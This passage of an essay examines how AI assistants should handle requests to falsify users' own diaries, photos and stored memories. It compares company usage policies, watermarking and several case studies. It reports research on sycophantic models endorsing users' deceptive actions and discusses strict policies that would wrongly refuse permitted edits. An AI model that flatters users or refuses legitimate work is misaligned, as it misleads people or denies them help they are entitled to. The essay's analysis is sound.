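This question is about what to make, like asking whether someone wants a letter in English or French. If the assistant will carry out any of the three options, Ana has no reason to lie, and the assistant can learn what to do from her answer without judging her motives. The question may also make her realise for the first time that she doesn't have to replace anything. The 2025 spec encourages clarifying questions when the right action depends on assumptions about a user's goals. Under the new version, according to Mowshowitz,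 GPT should check with people who might not endorse their request on reflection, and it can offer safer alternatives.

But the question avoids the rule only if the assistant is willing to act on any answer. If it plans to refuse whenever the user chooses replacement, it is still asking about intent to decide whether to refuse. It can honestly offer Ana all three options. If a claimant has already mentioned the benefits office, it shouldn't offer replacement. It should explain that it can't change the scores to support the claim, then offer what it can do.

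Some people will reveal their purpose anyway. Ana might answer, "Replace it, and keep last night's date. The hearing is on Monday." The assistant can't ignore her answer, so the rule on illicit behaviour now applies. Frank users still fare worse than secretive ones. That seems unavoidable for any assistant that takes account of what users say, and it is less troubling when, as here, the assistant didn't ask its question to catch them out.

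Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic's constitution for the model, published in January 2026, suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. This lets Claude decide without asking the user anything. Most people who ask an assistant to take the shouting out of last night's diary entry are presumably much like Ana, and few of them are preparing for court. People who ask it to raise three months of pain scores by two points each are more likely to have a claim pending, and even an honest patient could mislead a doctor with the altered scores.

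This approach treats secretive and frank users more equally, because it doesn't depend on what they admit. But it requires the assistant to guess how common each kind of user is, and nobody has published figures on who asks for changes to diaries or why. A mistaken guess would affect everyone who sends the same message. The approach works best when one answer suits nearly the whole group. For example, a labelled version would comfort Ana but be useless to a fraudster.

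### The assistant's own honesty

Both companies hold their models to a high standard of honesty, and Anthropic's is stricter than the one most people apply to themselves. But these standards mainly govern what an assistant tells people in its own voice, so they don't necessarily rule out writing Ana's sentence, "I kept my voice down". Under OpenAI's 2025 spec, the assistant should not by default mislead the user, either with false statements or by withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. Ana is both the user and the speaker of the sentence, and she knows that it is false.

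Anthropic's constitution makes the same distinction explicitly. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay or plays a role at a user's request. Whether Claude should help someone deceive others is a separate question, which depends on the harm the deception might do and the good that helping might do. So an assistant that refuses Ana by saying "I can't lie" gives the wrong reason, even if there is a good reason to refuse.

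The assistant's own honesty also matters elsewhere in the task. If Ana asks, "I'll always remember that I changed this, won't I?", a reassuring yes would mislead her, because research on source monitoring doesn't show that she will. If she asks whether the old text is gone, the assistant must not say yes unless it knows that the app hasn't kept a copy.

The harder case comes months later, if the assistant remembers the edit. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her year, and it writes, "You stayed calm when you and your sister argued about your father." The assistant is now making its own statement about Ana's past, not ghostwriting for her, and it has information showing that the statement is false. It could mention that she changed the entry, or leave the quarrel out if she would rather not read about it. But leaving it out might mislead her if she had asked specifically how she behaved that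 year.

Under OpenAI's new guidance on memory, as Mowshowitz describes it, GPT should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or giving away private information, and should work it in silently or naturally where possible. This is considerate when the assistant remembers that someone is vegetarian. But if it remembers that a diary entry is false, staying silent could leave the user believing the entry. An honest assistant would have to raise the subject, perhaps on a day when the user had happily forgotten it.

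### What the usage policies prohibit

Usage policies are addressed to Ana, not to the model. A company can suspend her account for breaking one, even if its assistant did everything she asked. The policies change often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Policy | Fraud and forgery | Impersonation and images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Prohibits illicit activities, fraud and scams | Prohibits impersonation, and using a real person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic |
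| Anthropic, September 2025 | Prohibits fraud and falsified documents, such as fake identity cards and licences | Prohibits impersonation and deceptive media |
| Google, December 2024 | Prohibits fraud, scams and other deceptive actions | Prohibits impersonating a living or dead person without disclosure in order to deceive |
| Meta, for its Llama 4 models, 2025 | Prohibits fraud and disinformation | Prohibits impersonating someone without consent or a legal right |
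| xAI, January 2025 | Prohibits fraud and scams | Prohibits violating people's privacy or publicity rights, and pornographic depictions of real people |

All five sets of rules clearly rule out helping someone falsify a symptom diary to win benefits. None of them addresses people who falsify their own private records and may be deceived by them later in life. The rules cover only victims other than the user, such as a bank, a customer or a person whose face appears in a fake picture.

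Some of the wording could still apply to family records. In an earlier example, an AI added a smile to a photo of Engel. She may never have agreed to the edit, and a convincing smile could confuse people about how she looked that evening. Read literally, OpenAI's clause on likeness could cover this. OpenAI is unlikely to have written it with party photos in mind, and Google advertises almost the same edit as a feature.

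Google and Meta also restrict passing off AI-generated content as human work. Google's rule applies when someone claims, in order to deceive, that a person alone created the content. Ana probably breaks it if she shows her sister the new entry and swears that she wrote every word that night. Meta's rule for Llama doesn't require an intent to deceive, so it could apply even if the assistant had only improved the style of an entry that Ana presented as her own writing. Neither rule depends on whether the entry is true, so Ana could break either one with an accurate diary that an assistant wrote, but not with a false one that she typed herself.

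### How closely models follow the rules

Published rules describe what a company is aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the spec as a formal framework for model behaviour and a target for training. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully match the spec, and according to Newsroom America, it said the same of the new version a year later.

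*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether 16 models from six developers followed their developers' published rules, covering more than 100 statements about behaviour. For each statement, the researchers' system generated test prompts and adapted them as it went along. A model from the same developer then judged whether each answer complied. The audit found systematic inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20%.

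Using a developer's own model as the judge makes a failure hard to dismiss, since the company can't easily blame a rival's standards. A pass is less informative, because if a company's models all treat making a diary entry more cheerful as harmless, the judge will approve that edit when the tested model makes it. The audit also dates from 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models available then.

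OpenAI now also tests its models against its own rules. It shared early results with the February 2025 version of the spec and acknowledged that some areas needed improvement. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a suite of tests for measuring how well models follow the spec. Such tests need cases with a known right answer, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new version's examples are too easy. The considerations in each example point the same way, so the examples don't show a model what to do when OpenAI's values conflict. Ana's request is difficult because her freedom and immediate relief conflict with her later understanding of her own life, so a model could do well on easy cases and still be unpredictable on hers.

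Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them, comes closer to her situation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with the AI.

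No participant in the study asked for a false diary entry, but the study suggests a risk that begins before Ana changes anything. An assistant that replies, "It sounds as if you were just being firm," may make her less likely to apologise to her sister, whatever she then does with the entry. It would also give her an excuse she hadn't thought of. The simulated conversations in *The Psychogenic Machine*, described earlier, suggest that models also often go along with a delusion that a user only hints at.

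Evidence on forged documents is more anecdotal. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT's new image generator could make convincing fake restaurant receipts, which people might use to claim false expenses. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company wanted to give users as much creative freedom as possible and that the images carried metadata showing their origin, and suggested that fake receipts could help teach people about money. OpenAI had largely put its rules on creativity ahead of its rules on fraud and relied on metadata to limit the damage, but a diary entry that Ana copies out of a chat has no such metadata.

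Nobody seems to have published a test of whether assistants will falsify a user's own diary. One could repeat Ana's request word for word and vary only the context, for example by adding a benefits form, a custody hearing, signs of mania or a teenager's account. Researchers would need to record whether the model agreed, whether it kept the original, whether it told the user if it hadn't, and whether it invented details, such as a cup for Ana to put down.

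## How an assistant could respond, case by case

Anyone who tests assistants on requests like Ana's has to decide what counts as a good answer. A permissive assistant would help with any lawful request people make about themselves. A strict assistant would decline to make false records that appear true. An adaptive assistant would help by default but change how it helps if the original would be lost or other people would rely on the result.

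### The case for each policy

A permissive assistant treats the diary as Ana's property and writes what she asks. Nearly everyone who asks for such an edit is presumably harmless, and nobody has shown that a single edit distorts anyone's memory ten years later. A refusal would mainly stop people who can't type the sentence themselves. The permissive policy also protects Ana's privacy, because she never has to explain why she is asking. It still rules out fraud and forgery, which are unlawful. "About themselves" has to mean that the record belongs to the user, since most diaries also mention other people.

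Even a strict assistant will correct Ana's entry, annotate it, delete it or write the calm evening as a story. It won't write something she knows is false in a form that readers will take as true, because some of those readers, including Ana at 45, have no say in the conversation. Scale is another reason to refuse, since a friend who forges one entry affects one diary, but an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could give people reason to doubt everyone's diaries, including the honest ones.

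The adaptive policy is based on the idea that a false sentence does the most damage when nobody can check it, so the assistant writes Ana's sentence but tries to keep the original. If she understands that the old text will disappear and still wants that, the assistant does as she asks. It declines when the false version would probably mislead someone else about something important, or when the user seems unable to make the choice.

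Responding case by case takes more judgement than the other policies, and models don't follow even simple rules perfectly. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Newer models may do better, but a policy with more steps gives them more chances to make a mistake.

### Forms of help

Annotation changes least, but Ana will still see the word "shouted" whenever she opens the entry, which is what she wanted to avoid.

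Keeping a second version beside the original solves that problem, provided each version has a line pointing to the other. Otherwise someone searching in ten years might find only the false one. For photos, Wu and colleagues recommend a permanent edit history that links the new image to the old one, with a comparison for each change and an easy way to undo it.

Ana could also ask for a labelled story, or for a letter to her sister that she never sends. In the letter she might write, "I wish I had asked you for help before I got so tired." A reader can see from "I wish" that she didn't ask. A story needs its label in the text itself, so that the label stays with it when she copies it into another app.

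If Ana can't bear to see the original, the assistant could seal it by moving it to a locked file or giving a copy to a friend she trusts. The visible entry then needs a short note that a sealed one exists, or she won't know to look for it at 45. A court could still demand the sealed file, and someone who knows her passwords could open it.

The assistant can also mention the risk to memory in a single sentence: "In a few years you may not remember that we changed this, so shall I leave a note?" The note is more useful than the warning, because warnings protect memory only some of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar pause before someone adds or removes a person in an old photo: "This is a 10-year memory, do you want to proceed?" Their participants made drastic changes more often to their ten-year-old photos than to newer ones. Such questions lose their effect if asked too often. OpenAI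 warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions can teach them to approve everything automatically.

### Provenance data and watermarks

Some photo software already attaches notes of this kind. Content Credentials, which Google adds to edited pictures, follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a camera or editing app saves a picture, it can attach a statement of which tool made or changed the file and when. It also adds a cryptographic signature, calculated from the statement and the image data with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the picture or its history without signing again, the check fails.

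The signature on a photo's credentials shows who recorded its history, but it can't show whether the picture is true, as Google explains on its help page for Google Photos. The app adds credentials whenever a user saves an AI edit, even if the original photo had none. Some cameras add them when the photo is taken. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 phones would attach credentials to every photo from their camera app.

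If someone uses Google Photos to add a smile to Engel's face, a panel called "How this was made" will show that AI edited the picture, but not that Engel wasn't smiling. Viewers also have to open the panel, and the web version of Google Photos doesn't have it. The app doesn't always sign or keep credentials when the phone is offline.

Credentials are easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and format changes among the causes. If Engel's friend sends a screenshot of the party photo to a family chat, the family will receive it without its credentials.

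A watermark can survive some of these steps because it is part of the picture. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, hides a signal that people can't see but a matching detector can find. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), the developers intend the signal to remain readable after cropping, compression, filters or a screenshot. OpenAI, which adds both SynthID and Content Credentials to its images, warns that heavy cropping or compression can still make the watermark undetectable. A watermark also carries less information than credentials. It indicates that a particular company's tool probably processed the file, but not what the tool changed or who asked for it.

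More people can now check for these watermarks. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that the detector was fully released on 7 October and covers models beyond those of Google and its initial partners. Apple's models are to follow, and Apple (2026) says it will add SynthID to most edited images later this year.

Text is much harder to mark. In the European Union, ChatGPT's text now carries a watermark called textGrain, which works through the choice of words. Suppose the model is completing "I spoke" and gives "quietly" a 60% chance and "softly" 40%. The software could prepare two versions of these chances, one with 80% and 20% and the other with 40% and 60%, which average out to the original. A secret key selects a version, and the model picks a word at random from it. A detector with the same key can't identify the watermark from a single word,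 but over a long passage it can check whether the words match the key's selections more often than chance would explain.

OpenAI tested textGrain with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. The share of watermarked texts it detected ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, before OpenAI strengthened the signal in the weaker languages. The EU's code of practice doesn't require a watermark in outputs of less than about 150 words, because short passages rarely contain enough evidence, so it wouldn't require one in a five-word sentence like "I kept my voice down." If Ana had a long entry rewritten, only approved institutions could check it with the text detector, and a positive result would look the same if she had asked for help with spelling.

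Credentials and watermarks can show Ana that a file changed, but they can't recover what it showed before. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes a new iPhone feature that comes closer to a sealed original. The owner switches the camera to a special mode, in which the sensor signs its raw data with a key that never leaves the sensor. The owner can later have Apple's servers check this "digital negative", turn it into a viewable picture and sign the result. Anything the owner then erases from the ordinary photo remains visible in the reference image beside it.

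This would protect a party photo well, but only if its owner thought of it before taking the photo. The feature needs an iPhone 18 Pro. At launch it is unavailable in China, and phones in the EU can display reference images but not capture them. Gregory adds that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the fraud checks cover photos taken of a screen. If they don't, a person could edit a picture, display it on a screen and take a signed photo of the false version.

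### Six requests and three policies

The table gives each assistant's likely response to the same six requests. In the disability case, the claimant has said what the diary is for.

| Request | Permissive | Strict | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's rewrite, keeping the original | Writes it | Offers a comment or a labelled story | Writes it and links the two versions |
| Ana's rewrite, overwriting the original | Replaces the entry | Won't write the false text, but will delete the entry | Offers to seal the original, then does as Ana asks |
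| Removing a former partner from holiday photos | Removes the partner | Crops or hides the photos | Edits copies and keeps the originals |
| Raising the scores in a diary for a disability claim | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Removing the doubts of a user who seems delusional | Makes the edit | Makes the edit, because the user believes it | Adds the new belief under the original |
| Editing photos for a parent with dementia | Has no clear rule, because the photos aren't the carer's | Restores photos and labels anything invented | Restores photos and makes invented scenes look invented |

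### Ana's diary

If Ana wants to keep the original, the strict assistant's refusal is hard to justify. She can still open the true account, little depends on it, and she came for comfort. She may get some from "How I wish I had behaved", but if she doesn't, she has had to listen to a machine's objections on a bad morning and gained nothing. The other two assistants both write the version she asked for. The adaptive one also adds a line that points to the original. If Ana removes that line, the original will still exist, but she may never look for it.

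The strict policy can fail if Ana wants to overwrite the entry. Deleting an entry doesn't falsify anything, so a strict assistant will delete last night's account on request, and Ana can then type in the calm version herself. The diary ends up as false as if the assistant had written it, and the original is lost too. The assistant could also refuse to delete entries, but then it would deny Ana something that anyone with a paper diary can do.

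Permissive and adaptive assistants reach the same result once Ana understands that the change is permanent. They differ in whether they send her a message to check first, and in what happens if she doesn't answer. The message could save the original of someone who hadn't thought about losing it, and it takes everyone else a few seconds. But if Ana edits her diary every week, fifty reminders a year would be nagging, so an adaptive assistant could ask once whether to keep all her originals from now on. Some people will say no and regret it, which both policies allow.

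### A former partner in the holiday photos

Dan is divorced and wants his ex-wife removed from twelve photos of a holiday in Crete. All three assistants would crop the photos or move them to a hidden album. They disagree about filling the space where she stood with an invented stretch of beach, because the new picture would show Dan on holiday alone.

The strict assistant has a point, but Dan won't forget he was married, and few of his friends would feel deceived by a picture on his wall. This request is probably also common, so the strict policy could produce more wrongful refusals here than in any other case. Asking Dan for a reason would be little better, because someone in his position might have to describe a death or an assault to a photo app before it would remove a face.

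Apple avoids the question by limiting the tool. According to *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, the Clean Up function in Apple's Photos app can't remove a picture's main subject. Dan could erase his ex-wife from a photo where she is a small figure by the pool, but not from a portrait. Software can apply this rule without knowing anything about his marriage. But how prominent she is in a photo has little to do with whether removing her would mislead anyone.

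The adaptive assistant edits copies and hides the originals. This may matter less to Dan than to his daughter, who could one day want a picture of her parents together. A permissive assistant that edits the original files might destroy the only one. The adaptive assistant could also protect other things in the photos. After one participant removed a crowd from a photo and lost a landmark too, Wu and colleagues proposed that apps let people mark signs and landmarks as protected, warn them before an edit removes one, and suggest blurring instead. If Dan says he needs the photos to show a court that his ex-wife never came on family holidays, all three assistants should decline.

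### The disability diary

The policies agree that an assistant should refuse to help a claimant who openly wants to record good days as bad ones for the benefits office. They also agree that it can instead help the claimant describe real symptoms more precisely, add entries for missed days, dated when they are written, or explain why four bad days a week are still disabling. The assistant shouldn't report the claimant. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality.

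If the claimant just writes, "Change Tuesday's pain from 4 to 8," both the permissive and the strict assistant make the change. The strict one does so because it has no sign that the claimant thinks 8 is false, and people do mistype numbers. Asking whether the diary is for a claim would conflict with the rule against asking about intent.

The adaptive assistant enters 8 and leaves the old number visible, with the date of the change. An honest patient loses very little by this, and the patient's doctor may want to know that the score was raised a week later. For a dishonest patient, the diary becomes much less useful for fraud. Honest claimants whose illness makes them forgetful are at a disadvantage, because a diary full of visible corrections may look unreliable to an assessor. But an assessor who found unmarked changes would probably trust the diary even less.

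### A user who seems delusional

Suppose a user wrote in their diary that the neighbour was in their flat, "but maybe I dreamt it", and now wants the assistant to delete the doubt. The permissive assistant has no reason to object, since the request is lawful and the diary is theirs. The strict assistant, which refuses to help with lies, has no reason to object either. The user sincerely believes the new version, so the edit counts as a correction, and a policy against lies doesn't help them even if they are ill.

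The adaptive assistant can suggest leaving the first entry as it is and writing underneath, "Sunday: I now feel sure that he was here." That records the new belief without erasing the doubt. It can also ask whether the person feels safe and suggest phoning someone they trust. Suggesting the call fits a rule OpenAI added in October 2025 on supporting people's ties to the wider world.

Neighbours do sometimes break into flats. If the assistant treats a stalking victim as a psychiatric patient, it insults someone in danger and may discourage them from going to the police. Keeping both statements helps the victim too, because a dated first account that keeps its doubts will be more credible than a tidied one.

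The hardest case is a user who insists on overwriting an entry. An adaptive assistant would normally give way, but this user may not be well enough to choose freely, so the assistant should probably leave the entry alone and say so. It will sometimes misjudge who is ill, and a user who can still type can make the change anyway.

### Photos for a parent with dementia

Rosa looks after her mother, who has dementia. She asks the assistant to repair a faded wedding picture and add names to a group portrait. She also asks it to put her late uncle into a photo of last summer's birthday party, because her mother keeps asking where he is.

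No policy forbids the repair or the names. In the study by Wu and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants suggested, unprompted, that photo editing could help people with memory difficulties. The researchers recommend low-risk edits, such as restoring, colouring and tidying pictures or adding cues, while a carer tells the story behind them. They advise extra caution with faces and bodies. Even colouring involves some invention, since nobody may remember what colour the bridesmaids wore, so a strict assistant would add a note.

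Whether to add the uncle is a much harder question. A permissive assistant can't appeal to Rosa's freedom, because the photos and the memories belong to her mother. If it treats a carer's wishes as the owner's, it will also obey a careless or dishonest carer. A strict assistant would add the uncle only with a label, but her mother may be unable to read or remember it. Refusing altogether could deprive a distressed woman of an hour's comfort, but agreeing could lead her to ask why her brother came to the party and then stopped visiting.

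An adaptive assistant could make a picture that doesn't look like a photograph, such as a watercolour of the two siblings, and suggest writing an explanation on the back for whoever inherits it. It might ask Rosa, "Would your mother take this for a real photo?" That question is about the picture and its viewer, so Rosa doesn't have to defend her motives. A real photo of the uncle might work just as well. Nobody has compared the two, and the small studies of reconstructed images in dementia care didn't measure the effect of adding dead relatives.

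### When the person asking isn't the owner

Under all of the policies, the assistant assumes that the person typing owns the diary. Suppose Leah's partner opens her laptop while she is at work, finds "he pushed me" in her diary and tells the assistant, "Change that to 'we argued' and delete the old version." The permissive assistant obeys. The strict assistant also obeys if he adds that the original was an exaggeration, because he is using her account and the request looks like Leah correcting herself.

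An adaptive assistant would try to keep the original, but that may not protect Leah. If it leaves a note that the original is in a folder called "Originals", the man asking for the change will know where to look. An email alert about the change could reach Leah, or he could read it first and become violent. Asking him whether he is Leah wouldn't give the assistant any useful information.

If the app kept deleted entries for a month and asked for a password before erasing them sooner, Leah would have some time to find out, unless he knows the password. But if she is deleting the entry herself because he is about to search the laptop, she needs it gone immediately. An app could offer both a recovery period and a fast way to erase everything, but each weakens the other. This is largely an account security problem, which no conversational policy can solve.

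The assistant can at least react to what he reveals. If he writes, "Do it before she gets home," all three assistants should decline, but they shouldn't message Leah or the police on their own initiative. OpenAI's 2025 rules allow a model to advise a user about a conflict with someone, but never to contact that person on its own. The rule prevents many disastrous misunderstandings, but here it also means that no assistant warns Leah.

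A person can also lose part of their history to an edit that nobody intended as abuse. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) describes Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition and found that her skin had been smoothed in a photo in her workplace newsletter. She said AI could "eradicate the hospital appointments and bullying I've been through". Staff had reportedly used AI only to rearrange images, and it isn't clear how the change happened.

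In separate tests, BBC Wales gave five assistants photos of people with visible differences, such as scars or skin conditions, and the instruction "make this person normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences, while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini then refused to edit a second photo. A bully could send that instruction, but so could someone who wants one picture of themselves without a scar. An assistant that refuses protects the bully's target, but it also tells the other user what they may do with their own face. Because assistants respond differently, either user can also try another one.

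### Agents with access to everything

An agent is an assistant that can act in the user's accounts as well as answer questions. Suppose Ana's agent can reach her diary, messages, calendar and backups, and she tells it to "make everything match". It could rewrite the entry, delete her midnight apology from her phone, change the title of the calendar reminder that was called "Say sorry to my sister", and replace the backup. The original message, reminder or backup might have shown Ana at 45 that the rewritten entry was wrong.

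A permissive agent would do all of it, since the accounts are hers, although her sister would still have the apology. A strict agent wouldn't write false entries but could delete the messages, which would remove much of the same evidence. An adaptive agent would change only the diary and keep a copy. It also shouldn't volunteer which other records contradict the new story, because that would give her a checklist for a cover-up she hadn't thought of.

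OpenAI takes the cautious approach in its 2025 rules for agents. The agent and user should agree on what the agent may change, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. Before an irreversible step, the agent should consider making a backup. In OpenAI's example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the agent suggests archiving them instead. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects an agent to fill in details missing from loose instructions while carefully controlling its effects on the world. An agent asked to "fix last night's entry" therefore shouldn't change the calendar too.

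Under the 2025 rules, the agent may not go beyond the agreed scope even for the user's own good, so it can't secretly keep a backup that Ana has told it to erase. It can ask her to approve the whole plan once, with the backup as a separate item, which is less tiresome than asking about every file. If she and her sister are already in a legal dispute, all three agents should leave the records alone.

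Standing instructions may be more dangerous than single edits. Ana could tell her agent, "From now on, take the arguments out of my diary," and then forget she had said it. The agent would falsify her entries for years without her asking again or even reading the changes. OpenAI requires every grant of authority to have a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. The rule isn't about diaries, but a yearly request to renew the instruction would remind Ana that her diary isn't a full account.

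### A false biography in the assistant's memory

People can also ask an assistant to remember something false about them. Omar stopped drinking six months ago and is tired of hearing about it, so he tells his assistant, "Remember that I've never had a problem with alcohol." That false memory can affect every later answer the assistant gives, while a false diary entry has an effect only when someone reads it. The assistant might suggest a wine tour for his birthday or leave his past drinking out of a summary he takes to a new doctor.

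A permissive assistant stores the sentence. A strict one refuses, which is irritating for someone who only wants to be left in peace. An adaptive one can store what he really wants: "Don't bring up my drinking unless I do." It could then plan a birthday without wine and not explain why. When he asks for the medical summary, it would have to ask whether to include his drinking, which he may find intrusive.

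The strict policy can also go wrong when the user is telling the truth. A trans woman might ask her assistant to remember that she was a girl at school. If the assistant calls this false because it conflicts with an old school report, it mistakes a statement about who she is for a forgery. Other users may want a character for a game or a confident version of themselves for interview practice. The assistant can label these when it stores them and use them only for those purposes.

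The assistant should also record the source and date of what it remembers. "Omar said this on 5 December" is safer than a bare fact because Omar can question it later. This matters even more when someone else can use the account. Leah's partner could use her account to type, "Remember that I often imagine things when I'm upset." If she asked months later whether he really pushed her, the assistant could gently remind her that she tends to imagine things. If it showed her the stored sentence and when it was entered, she might notice that she was at work at the time.
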